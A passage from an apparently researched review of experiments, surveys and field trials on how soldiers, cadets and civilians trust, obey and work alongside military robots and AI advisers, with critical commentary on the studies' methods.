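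Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with a simulated base defense. A software agent recommended a plan for using uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and displayed an alternative. Each participant worked through 24 scenarios, eight at each level of transparency. The available information supported the agent's preferred plan in 63 percent of the scenarios and the alternative in the rest. Participants performed better as the agent displayed more information. When it showed its reasons, they accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. They reported more trust when it also showed its predictions. The extra information neither slowed them down nor increased their workload.

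In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated the information about uncertainty from the predictions. Showing uncertainty improved participants' decisions, most clearly when they had to reject the agent's plan because the alternative was better. Their trust ratings did not rise significantly. This is a better result for calibrated trust than a rise in both would have been, because participants got better at catching errors without becoming more trusting in general.

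Experiments with a simulated squad robot that adapts to the squad's tactics on its own were less consistent. In one, showing the robot's reasons increased trust, but also showing its uncertainty did not increase it further. In another, showing the robot's predictions improved trust and participants' understanding of the situation, and showing uncertainty again added no benefit. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where and in what format displaying uncertainty helps.

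In simulated convoys, participants watched for threats around their own vehicle while a software agent suggested route changes for several others. Brief explanations made participants less likely to follow bad suggestions, but superfluous information hurt their performance. Gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in their ability to control their attention also affected how well people worked with such agents, so one display may not suit everyone in a platoon.

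These participants sat at screens and compared plans. A corporal behind a wall has far less time to read and may be able to use only the first level. Explanations also expose some errors less well than others. If an enemy builds a convincing dummy tank, software can truthfully show the turret and tracks that led it to report a tank, and the explanation will make the mistake more persuasive.

### Dividing the work

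An army also has to decide which tasks the machine gets and who assigns them. A US Air Force experiment in 2019 compared two ways of assigning tasks. Twenty-four participants defended a simulated base with several uncrewed vehicles, each working with either a human or a software teammate. In two of their four 30-minute trials, the participant directed the work and the teammate carried out assigned tasks. In the other two, each had a role and handled the tasks that came with it.

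Fixed roles led to better team performance on every measure and less work for the operator. Teams with a software teammate performed as well as all-human teams, but participants communicated more with a human teammate and rated that teammate as more trustworthy and reliable. Questionnaire ratings may therefore be a poor guide to team performance. The comparison between human and software teammates is weaker than the comparison between ways of working, because each participant tried both ways of working but had only one kind of teammate. A moderate difference between the teammates could easily have gone unnoticed.

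The experiment supports giving a machine a clear job of its own. But the roles in the simulation stayed fixed, so the results don't show how a team should recover when the machine can no longer do that job.

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues let an autonomous robot assign tasks to people in factory-style experiments. The robot assigned tasks better than a human worker did, and people preferred to give it control. This is good evidence for Sparrow and Henschke's claim that people will accept a machine's direction when it makes the team more efficient. But a badly assigned task in a factory wastes only a few minutes, and people might be less willing to give control to a robot that decided who entered a building first.

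Wright, Lakhmani and Chen, of the Army Research Laboratory, had 32 participants work with a robot in a simulated cordon and search, in which troops seal off an area and then search it. The robot communicated in either a directive or a nondirective style. Its style mattered less than the participants' task load.

Few experiments of this kind use military personnel. In one that did, 28 participants completed ten missions in a realistic combat simulator, sometimes with software that suggested when to switch tasks and let teams reallocate work. With the software, they achieved more for the same mental effort and communicated better. The gains varied by role and team, so an army should be wary of applying an average result to every post.

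### Orders from a robot

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks if an experimenter insisted. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants at the University of Manitoba in Canada renamed computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. Each participant's experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice.

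IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that a person in the next room controlled the robot's speech and gestures, although the researchers described it as highly advanced AI. The researchers told participants twice that they could quit at any time. Anyone who tried to quit heard increasingly firm prompts and was finally told that the experiment required them to continue. The session ended if the participant kept objecting, or after 80 minutes.

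In one experiment, 46 percent of participants worked for the full 80 minutes under a robot, compared with 86 percent under an actor. Many obeyed the robot reluctantly, and some argued with it first. Two of the researchers wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they had expected people to more or less ignore the robot.

The researchers also noted that participants might assume the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd, or treat a person behind it as the real authority. If they saw a person as the authority, the experiment is weaker evidence about robots themselves, since someone who kept renaming files may have been obeying the university. But the result may then be more relevant to an army, where an officer stands behind every robot. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), the researchers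 were careful to say that people had been less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human.

Other researchers varied the robot and the task. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, had people rename files for a disc-shaped robot and for a computer server that could speak. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, returned to fake electric shocks in a milder version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took part under a professor and 20 under a robot. In the most recent experiment, Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo (2025) used the file task again. According to ScienceBlog, they randomly assigned people to work under a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot.

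| Experiment | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, 2013 | 86% | 46% |
| Renaming files, 2016 | 86% | 38% (disc), 50% (server) |
| Giving fake shocks, 2023 | 90% | 90% |
| Renaming files, 2025 | 75% | 63% |

The shock experiment is too small to establish that a robot can have as much authority as a professor, though its result suggests this. With 20 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Almost everyone obeyed, which also left little room for a difference to appear. The file experiments are stronger evidence that people obey robots less than they obey humans, but still often.

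In the 2025 experiment, participants under the robot worked more slowly and less effectively, according to SWPS University, where the researchers ran the study. Someone who stayed at the desk but hardly worked still counts as obedient in the table. If an army put a robot in charge of a tedious job, such as filling sandbags, the soldiers might all stay but fill fewer bags.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no sign that obedience depended on the robot's body or on whether it seemed to act on its own, but de Boisboissel expects soldiers to care a great deal about who is driving a robot and from where. The experiment doesn't really contradict this prediction, because the participants didn't need protection and so had no reason to care who was controlling the robot.

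#### Air Force cadets

A set of experiments funded by the US Air Force comes closer to military work. Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked people to find four types of hostile vehicle in blurry radar images. Participants could practice until they felt ready for a test. A coach sat beside them or, for some civilians, appeared on a screen. Whenever they asked to take the test, which did not exist, the coach urged them to keep practicing, up to four times. After every 25 images the computer displayed an invented score just above the pass mark, so participants had a good reason to think the coach was wrong. The robot coaches gave programmed responses to events in the task, with no hidden operator.

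After first asking to stop, the 60 civilians kept going for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach, but for just under 10 minutes with either a Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. The difference was very large (d of about 1.4). The 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy kept going for 27.6 minutes with a human coach and between 8 and 11 minutes with a robot (d of about 2). A third robot, the six-foot Baxter, did no better with the cadets than the smaller robots. Unlike the people renaming files for Pepper, participants found the vehicles about as accurately under every kind of coach, perhaps because they still expected a test.

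The researchers thought cadets might obey a robot more than civilians would, because the academy trains them to follow a chain of command. The cadets were not more obedient, although the researchers didn't compare the two groups statistically. The human coach in the cadet experiment was a fourth-year cadet, while most participants were in their first year. If the participants knew this, her seniority may explain some of the gap between obedience to her and obedience to the robot.

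The 10 minutes are also hard to interpret. There was no group without a coach, so nobody knows how long people would have kept practicing without one. Several participants complained that the coaches' feedback hadn't helped them, which may have weakened the robots' authority. Neither problem affects the finding that people persist much longer for a human than for a robot, because all the coaches followed the same script.

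#### Colleagues and headsets

A robot may be more persuasive as a colleague than as a boss. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a Nao robot try to change people's answers in tests of attention and memory. It acted as a peer with some participants and as an authority that controlled rewards and penalties with others, and it was more persuasive as a peer. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson suggested that people obey an authority only if they consider it legitimate, which depends partly on feeling that they share an identity and goals with it. If so, a private might sometimes be more likely to act on a suggestion from software than on an order from it.

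People may obey software even when it has no physical body. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either an animated character on a screen or a human on a video call ask people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45 percent of participants did all 18, whether the character or the human gave the instructions. This is closer to the private's headset than any of the robot experiments, but embarrassment is much less serious than being shot at.

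### Following a robot in an emergency

Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated emergency. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot labeled as an emergency guide and controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers, most of them students, to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way. Then the corridor filled with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot's directions toward an exit they hadn't seen before, away from the marked door they had come in by.

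In smaller follow-up trials, the robot made more obvious mistakes. Some people still followed its directions to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most did not leave by the door they had entered through.

The experiment is often explained by automation bias, which may well be right for the volunteers who had watched the robot fail minutes earlier. But the volunteers also had some reason to follow it. The robot was in a university building, it was labelled as a guide for getting people out, and a back exit could have been safer than a smoky corridor. They may also have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment, or assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. Soldiers can't assume that a robot will lead them to safety, since an enemy may have tampered with it or blocked its route.

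*Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (Agrawal and Williams) describes an experiment in an ordinary building, where a large robot guarded an exit and used its arms, its torso and changes in its tone of voice to give people instructions. About 60 percent complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any authority. Those who complied saw it as less aggressive than those who refused did, which suggests that they trusted it more than they feared it. They may also have found it easier to obey than to argue with a machine.

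Combat differs from these settings in ways that could raise or lower obedience. Participants could leave when they liked, whereas a soldier who ignores a captain's order may face a court-martial. That would make soldiers more obedient when a robot passes on a human order. On the other hand, the robots in the obedience experiments asked participants to spend time or effort or, in one case, to harm a stranger, and soldiers may refuse to risk their lives because a robot tells them to. Hepworth and colleagues list other pressures in war that can change how people deal with machines, including injury, impaired senses, mental exhaustion and the death of a leader. An exhausted soldier might follow a robot because thinking is too much effort, or might stop noticing the robot.

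Student samples are a further difficulty. The Air Force cadets, like those in a target-identification experiment at West Point, had some military training, but they were 19 years old on average and had not led troops in combat. Most participants in these experiments also spent only about an hour with their machine. A squad that has lived with a robot for six months will have seen it fail many times and may have learned when to ignore it. A handler of the kind Wood proposes would be an extreme case of such familiarity. An hour-long experiment can show how people treat an unfamiliar machine, which is useful for understanding the first day of a deployment.

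### Loyalty to a robot teammate

Sharing a team with a robot can affect how people treat both the robot and other people. Fraune and colleagues (2017) had people and robots compete in mixed teams. Participants described the robots on their own team more favorably. According to Haring and colleagues, they also punished humans on the rival team more, with a blast of unpleasant noise, to spare their robot teammate.

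Participants developed this loyalty toward machines they had only just met, and a squad that had depended on a robot for months might feel it much more strongly. In a village, the people outside the team would include civilians, and putting a robot's safety ahead of theirs would be both wrong and illegal. The experiment doesn't show that soldiers would do this. A noise blast does no lasting harm, the game set the teams against each other, and soldiers have rules of engagement that the participants lacked.

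The same loyalty could be useful if it made soldiers more willing to cover a robot that was protecting them. But a commander who has decided to leave three robots behind to guard a withdrawal needs soldiers who are willing to leave them. Since the effect seems to come from membership of the team, a unit could keep some machines in a common pool, as de Boisboissel's robot support group does, and assign them to squads only for a mission. A laboratory could cheaply test whether this would weaken the attachment.

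### Robots as rivals

People can react differently when the robot is an opponent. Kshirsagar and colleagues (2019) had participants compete against a robot for money at a dull counting task. When the robot did better, people liked it less, thought themselves less competent and put in slightly less effort, even though the robot had no stake in the result. An army that publicly ranks soldiers and machines by marksmanship might see something similar, although soldiers who expect to fight beside the winning machine could also be glad that it shoots well.

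Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine workers losing their jobs either to other people or to robots. Participants generally preferred that a human should replace someone else, but were more inclined to prefer a robot when the job was their own. Being replaced by a machine seems less insulting, because people don't compare themselves with a machine as they would with a colleague. A rifleman who loses a post to a gun robot may therefore resent it less than one who loses it to the soldier who operates the robot. These losses were imagined, however, and hurt pride is only part of the harm of losing a career.

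Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) open their work on everyday conflicts between people and robots with a resident carrying shopping to a small apartment-building elevator just as a delivery robot arrives and needs it too. Soldiers and robots could have a similar conflict over who goes first at a narrow bridge or a charging point. A platoon leader can decide this in advance, but the resident and the delivery robot have to settle it between themselves. How people settle such conflicts without a commander is therefore most relevant to a unit whose leader is dead or out of contact.

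### Sacrificing a robot

Few people would object if a commander sacrificed a robot to save soldiers. Nijssen and colleagues (2019) tested how strong this preference is by asking people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Some participants also read a story that presented the robot as having thoughts and feelings. People were more reluctant to sacrifice a robot when it seemed more human, especially when the story described it as having feelings.

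The participants were answering questions about a made-up case, and nobody lost anything whichever way they chose. A soldier whose friends are wounded would probably not hesitate long before sacrificing a tracked vehicle with a machine gun. Hesitation is more likely with a machine that has a voice, a name and a history with the squad, and soldiers have become attached to much plainer robots. An army wants its soldiers to be willing to lose robots, so it has a reason to be careful about how human it makes them. It would probably lose little by doing so, because in the radar experiment the modified vacuum cleaner kept people practicing for as long as the humanoid robots did.

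## Surveys of officers and cadets

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were civilians, but surveys can reach officers who may one day send a robot forward and cadets who will soon lead platoons. Researchers can also ask about machines that don't exist yet. But most surveys record opinions about hypothetical machines and wars. An experiment at West Point in 2025 avoided part of this problem by recording whether cadets changed their answers after receiving advice.

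### How a conjoint experiment works

If a researcher asks officers whether they would trust a military AI system, each officer may picture a different machine. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher describes the machine and varies its features at random. An officer might first rate a supervised drone that gathers intelligence and harms nobody, then an autonomous ground robot that carries out strikes and kills many civilians. With enough ratings, the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects officers' trust.

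Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, ran such an experiment in October 2023 with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he reported nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) gives fuller results and seems to use the same survey, since the date, colleges, features and some of the officers' comments match.

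Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war between the United States and an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied: the platform (ground, air or space), its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of friendly soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it. The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

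score = (rating − 1) / 4

A neutral rating of 3 becomes 0.5. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, and systems that shared control with a person averaged 0.68. The effect of full autonomy is the difference:

0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09

The comparison is fair because the other eight features were assigned at random. Both groups of descriptions therefore contain about the same mix of strikes, casualties and regulations, and differ systematically only in autonomy.

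When each officer gives nine ratings, 800 ratings are less informative than one rating from each of 800 people, because an officer who is wary of all machines will give lower ratings all nine times. The analysis therefore has to treat each officer's ratings as related, as Lushenko's does.

### What raised and lowered officers' trust

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0–1 scale) | Equivalent on the 1–5 scale |
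|---|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust far more than any other factor in the table. Officers also trusted a system more if it saved more soldiers, but this effect was smaller. One officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, though the law of war sets no such ratio.

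Neither the platform nor another country's use of the technology, even China's or Russia's, made a meaningful difference to officers' trust in it. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if a rival also had it, but some felt less confident in that case. One pointed out that China might already have developed ways to defeat a technology it used itself.

Regulation increased trust. Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lushenko nonetheless emphasizes international oversight, and one officer wrote that it was important for ensuring compliance with international law.

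The features also interacted. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes, and one officer wanted at least 95 percent precision from a strike system if there was no human to hold accountable. The same officer might accept much less from an unarmed scout. The −0.09 for full autonomy is an average over all the purposes in the survey, so it probably understates how much autonomy reduces officers' trust in weapons and overstates how much it reduces their trust in radio relays.

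The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person. This fits Scharre's case for the centaur.

Lushenko concludes that officers are skeptical of AI and that their trust is "not a foregone conclusion". The evidence supports the second claim well, but the first depends on what counts as skepticism. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 for trust, above the neutral midpoint. Average trust fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, when the system killed the most civilians.

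That result also points to a problem with the question. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers already knew the outcome when they gave their ratings. A system that did exactly what its designers intended and killed hundreds of civilians would be reliable, but few officers would give it a 5. The ratings for such a system probably measure disapproval of the outcome more than doubt about the machine.

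Some descriptions were also odd because their features varied independently. An officer could read, for example, about a communications relay that killed many civilians. Lushenko accepts that such combinations may look unrealistic but argues that they resemble the uncertainty of military planning. This is only partly convincing, since lacking information is different from having strange information. The officers do seem to have read the descriptions carefully, because their answers to one repeated at the end matched their earlier answers 87 percent of the time.

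### From the battlefield to the war room

The 2026 paper presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read a scenario in which "US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled military technology", and the features included strikes, soldiers saved and ground platforms. An officer would more likely picture a weapon or a scout than software advising a president.

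Lushenko argues that the results probably apply at every level of war, because senior officers connect battlefield operations to strategy and may judge AI by similar standards at each level. He also cites research in which senior British officers drew on largely the same considerations for tactical, operational and strategic uses. But the same consideration can matter more for one use than for another. Precision, for example, is much harder to define for advice on ending a war than for a missile. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his view repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios, which would be a much better test.

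### Cadets who accepted less precision

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed the most to the mission.

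This suggests that cadets accepted less accuracy in exchange for success. Lushenko rejects the usual explanation that young people are too optimistic about technology, but the experiment can't show why the cadets did so. They may value winning more than their seniors do. They may also be less aware of the consequences of misidentifying a target, since few of them have had to deal with them. Or they may be used to software that makes mistakes and expect to correct it. Each explanation would require different training, so it would be worth asking cadets to explain their ratings.

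The cadets' youth alone is a poor reason to follow their judgment. In the discussion that Lushenko and colleagues recorded, Sparrow objected to the idea that armies should defer to "digital natives", people who grew up with computers. He said familiarity can help people see that old fears were silly, but can also stop them from noticing that the fears were justified. Henschke added that we can't judge whether a machine deserves trust by whether people trust it.

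### Air support for troops under fire

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied troops who had worked with real drones. These troops direct air strikes, and they include joint terminal attack controllers, who guide aircraft onto targets near friendly forces. The study appeared in Foreign Affairs in 2017 as "Why Don't Troops Trust Drones". According to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, the troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire.

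People made the decisions for the drones of that period. The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, can fly on autopilot, but people choose its targets. The troops were therefore comparing a pilot overhead with a remote pilot, so the finding is more about distance than autonomy. It fits de Boisboissel's prediction that infantry will trust a remotely driven robot more if the driver is close to the fighting.

Drone operators in particular disputed the findings. They had a stake in the argument, because aircraft that ground troops don't want may lose missions and standing, but they also knew better than most what their aircraft could do. Both groups may have been right, since a preference doesn't show which aircraft would have protected the troops better. Finding that out would require comparing response times, hits and mistakes on similar missions. The preference still matters to a commander, because a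 controller who doubts a drone may wait for a jet while the squad is in danger.

### Australian cadets and Finnish officers

In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka analyze a survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. They conclude that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". The survey covered the risks and benefits cadets saw in these systems, how automation might affect respect for military work, and whether they would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves.

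Lushenko's experiment did not cover competition for tasks. An officer can trust a robot completely and still not want it to take over the part of the job that made soldiering worthwhile. Galliott and colleagues connect this reluctance to recruitment. In their view, militaries trying to attract technically skilled cadets have come to behave more like ordinary employers and less like institutions that people join out of duty. They also warn of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgments because machines leave them too little practice.

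Lushenko has criticized earlier research on Australian and South Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental. Descriptive surveys can show what cadets think, but they are weak evidence of what would change their minds. "The right conditions" might include precision, supervision or better pay, and researchers would need to vary these separately to see which matter.

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports that officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025, strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed on the loop. Taken literally, that is a weak condition, because the machine can act without anyone's approval. One of the American officers in Lushenko's study wanted a stricter one, writing that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But the Finnish officers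 may have taken "on the loop" to mean human involvement in general. An army that used such a survey to justify giving humans only the power to stop a machine might find that its officers had expected humans to approve the machine's actions first.

### An experiment that recorded changed answers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether cadets follow bad advice from a machine. In May 2025 they invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022. They were drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

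Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shapes of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the source as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. No AI analyzed the pictures. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time.

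The main analysis covered only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and participants couldn't check the advice.

| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
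| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer after advice from an extensively tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| General trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI (20 of 516 rounds, compared with 143 of 1,592), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates in the third row are about twice as high because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong. They also adjust for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI.

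The cadets and the public had almost the same general trust in AI, even though they behaved very differently. Their answers to more specific questions also differed. The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did and saw more benefits in it, but they also worried more about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree.

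Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. For the public, the description made almost no difference. Neither group clearly distinguished between advice from an AI and advice from a human. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the description as a sign that their trust is better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the source described as tested was no more accurate than the other one, so listening to it more didn't help them. To show that trust matches a machine's real reliability, an experiment would need some sources to be more accurate than others.

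The figures for algorithm aversion, in the fourth row, need even more caution. The 236 cadets made 1,180 identifications in the easier rounds and received AI advice after about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520. That is close to the 516 rounds on which the paper bases its percentages, so those rounds seem to include ones in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting good advice. Since cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly in practice, such cases could account for much of their 44.4 percent aversion rate. The rate therefore doesn't show that cadets refused good advice almost half the time, and it is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer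 because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. Cadets who are good at rejecting bad advice might still miss something the machine failed to report.

### Why training may not explain the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more in its headline than the experiment can support. West Point teaches cadets about AI and making decisions in war, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped. But they say they cannot prove it, because the experiment did not randomly assign young people to West Point or civilian life.

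The groups differed in many other ways. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part had volunteered. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public, and more of the cadets studied science or engineering. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a source described as extensively tested. The cadets' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and the researchers couldn't adjust for how much each group cared about telling friend from enemy.

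The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task didn't change and most people still know little about AI. But they admit that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from the spread of AI tools since 2022. By 2025 many people had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, and that experience alone might make anyone more careful.

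One result counts slightly against the idea that lessons about AI explain the difference. Once the researchers took account of whether someone was a cadet, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow its bad advice. The cause might instead be military training in general, the kind of person who applies to West Point, or something the researchers didn't measure.

An army could test the effect of AI lessons at fairly little cost by randomly assigning half of a cadet class to take them in the fall and the other half in the spring, then testing everyone in December. If the first half followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, the difference would be due to the lessons. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the results suggest such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not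 representative of the average military right now".

### Approving of a machine without trusting it

Lushenko ran another survey at the two war colleges in October 2023, this time asking officers about both trust and support. Four groups of officers read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a fifth read a description without these details (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*).

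Compared with that fifth group, officers trusted AI 18.8 percent less when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 percent less when a human oversaw those decisions. Support was also 18.3 percent lower for strategic AI under machine oversight, but about 6.5 percent higher for tactical AI under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls minotaur warfare. Officers supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it.

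Lushenko regards this as a serious problem and suggests that officers feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare against their preferences. In the later discussion with Sparrow and Henschke, he said that military leaders promote AI as a game changer and that senior officers have adopted this view. That may be true, but supporting a machine without trusting it can also be reasonable. A captain may expect a robot to fail one time in three and still want to send it through a door first rather than a soldier. But the same captain would be foolish to support an unreliable machine that chose targets in a crowded street. Surveys could separate the two attitudes by asking officers what they would use if the machine were unavailable.

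Lushenko invited every US Army chaplain to take a survey about drone strikes and found that chaplains could consider a strike legitimate but support it less. Soldiers' judgments about whether a weapon is lawful, whether they want the army to have it, and whether it will work are therefore separate.

Lushenko and Sparrow applied the same distinction between human and machine oversight in a survey of cadets. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) challenges the assumption that junior personnel will automatically trust AI. Lushenko's summary says that cadets can learn to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI in strategic decisions. A survey can show that the attitudes are similar, but it can't show that training could produce them. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research found trust in AI in theory, along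 with conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it.

The war-college studies used convenience samples, people the researcher could easily reach. Random assignment allows fair comparisons within such a group but doesn't make it typical of the army. War-college students are successful senior officers, many of them close to posts where they would decide what to buy. They are unlikely to walk behind an armed robot or repair one. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches, whose experience may make them more or less prone to these mistakes.

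Respondents also had information about the imagined wars that nobody has in a real one. Lushenko's officers knew how precise the system was and how many people it would kill. An officer in the field would have a contractor's test report, a few weeks of experience and whatever other units were saying. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His officers also answered in 2023, before the US military used AI extensively to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. Some of them may since have seen such systems succeed or fail, and could rate them quite differently today.

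## Field trials of mixed platoons

Officers who answer surveys rate machines they have only read about, while soldiers in a field trial have to charge the robot's batteries, keep its radio link working and decide whether to move before it does. The US Army has run trials of mixed platoons since 2023, mostly with ground robots that soldiers steered by remote control. These trials provide fairly good evidence of how many people the robots need, but much less evidence of whether soldiers rely on the robots when they should or whether units with robots fight better.

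### Fort Moore and Fort Irwin

The Fort Moore platoon changed as the army experimented with it. In 2023, General Rainey described an early version in which 20 soldiers with four robotic vehicles attacked a building, according to Military Times. Robots with smoke generators hid the soldiers while they crossed open ground. Small drones dropped camera robots onto rooftops, and even smaller drones flew in through the windows and sent back a plan of the interior. Then robot dogs went in to look for hazards and enemy troops.

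The later version had 18 soldiers, all infantry by trade, with three gun robots, two robot dogs and several drones. An American rifle squad has nine soldiers, so the platoon used as many people as two squads. Young and Winstead describe it as the smallest arrangement that might work in combat, and say it depended on which soldiers and machines were available. The platoon is therefore weak evidence of the best size.

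With help from the manufacturers' representatives, soldiers learned to use all the equipment in about a week and to fix common faults in about two weeks. They then practiced against opponents who could choose their own tactics.

In March 2024 the platoon went to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, and fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy there. The platoon supported a cavalry squadron and a parachute infantry battalion, but its operators still answered to their own platoon leader through their section leaders.

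Young and Winstead report that the drones had "tremendous success", destroying whole platoons and armored vehicles before any soldier fired. They don't give the losses on each side or compare the results with those of a similar unit without robots. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers, but they needed tougher construction, better power supplies and a longer control range. A drone that relayed the radio signal extended this range, so Young and Winstead recommend giving the platoon an extra drone just for relaying. The gun robots couldn't drive with their camera masts raised. So when the robot-dog operators weren't using their dogs, they flew small drones to check ground that the gun robots couldn't see.

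The regiment at Fort Irwin was also building an integrated platoon of its own, to work with tanks and other armored vehicles. Military Times doesn't give its size. Rainey said the platoon would start with defensive positions because the robots couldn't yet keep up with armored units on the move. He also suggested adding four robots, ten soldiers and a couple of armored carriers to a company of 14 tanks. That would be two and a half extra soldiers per robot, though some of the soldiers would presumably have other jobs, such as resupply.

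This account, like most accounts of such trials, comes from the sponsor. Captain Timothy Young commanded the experimental company and knew the platoon better than any visitor could, but he also had reasons to present it well. The problems he and Winstead admit are more convincing than the successes they claim, because an officer who wants more robots has little reason to invent faults such as short range and weak batteries.

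### Two control vehicles for four robots

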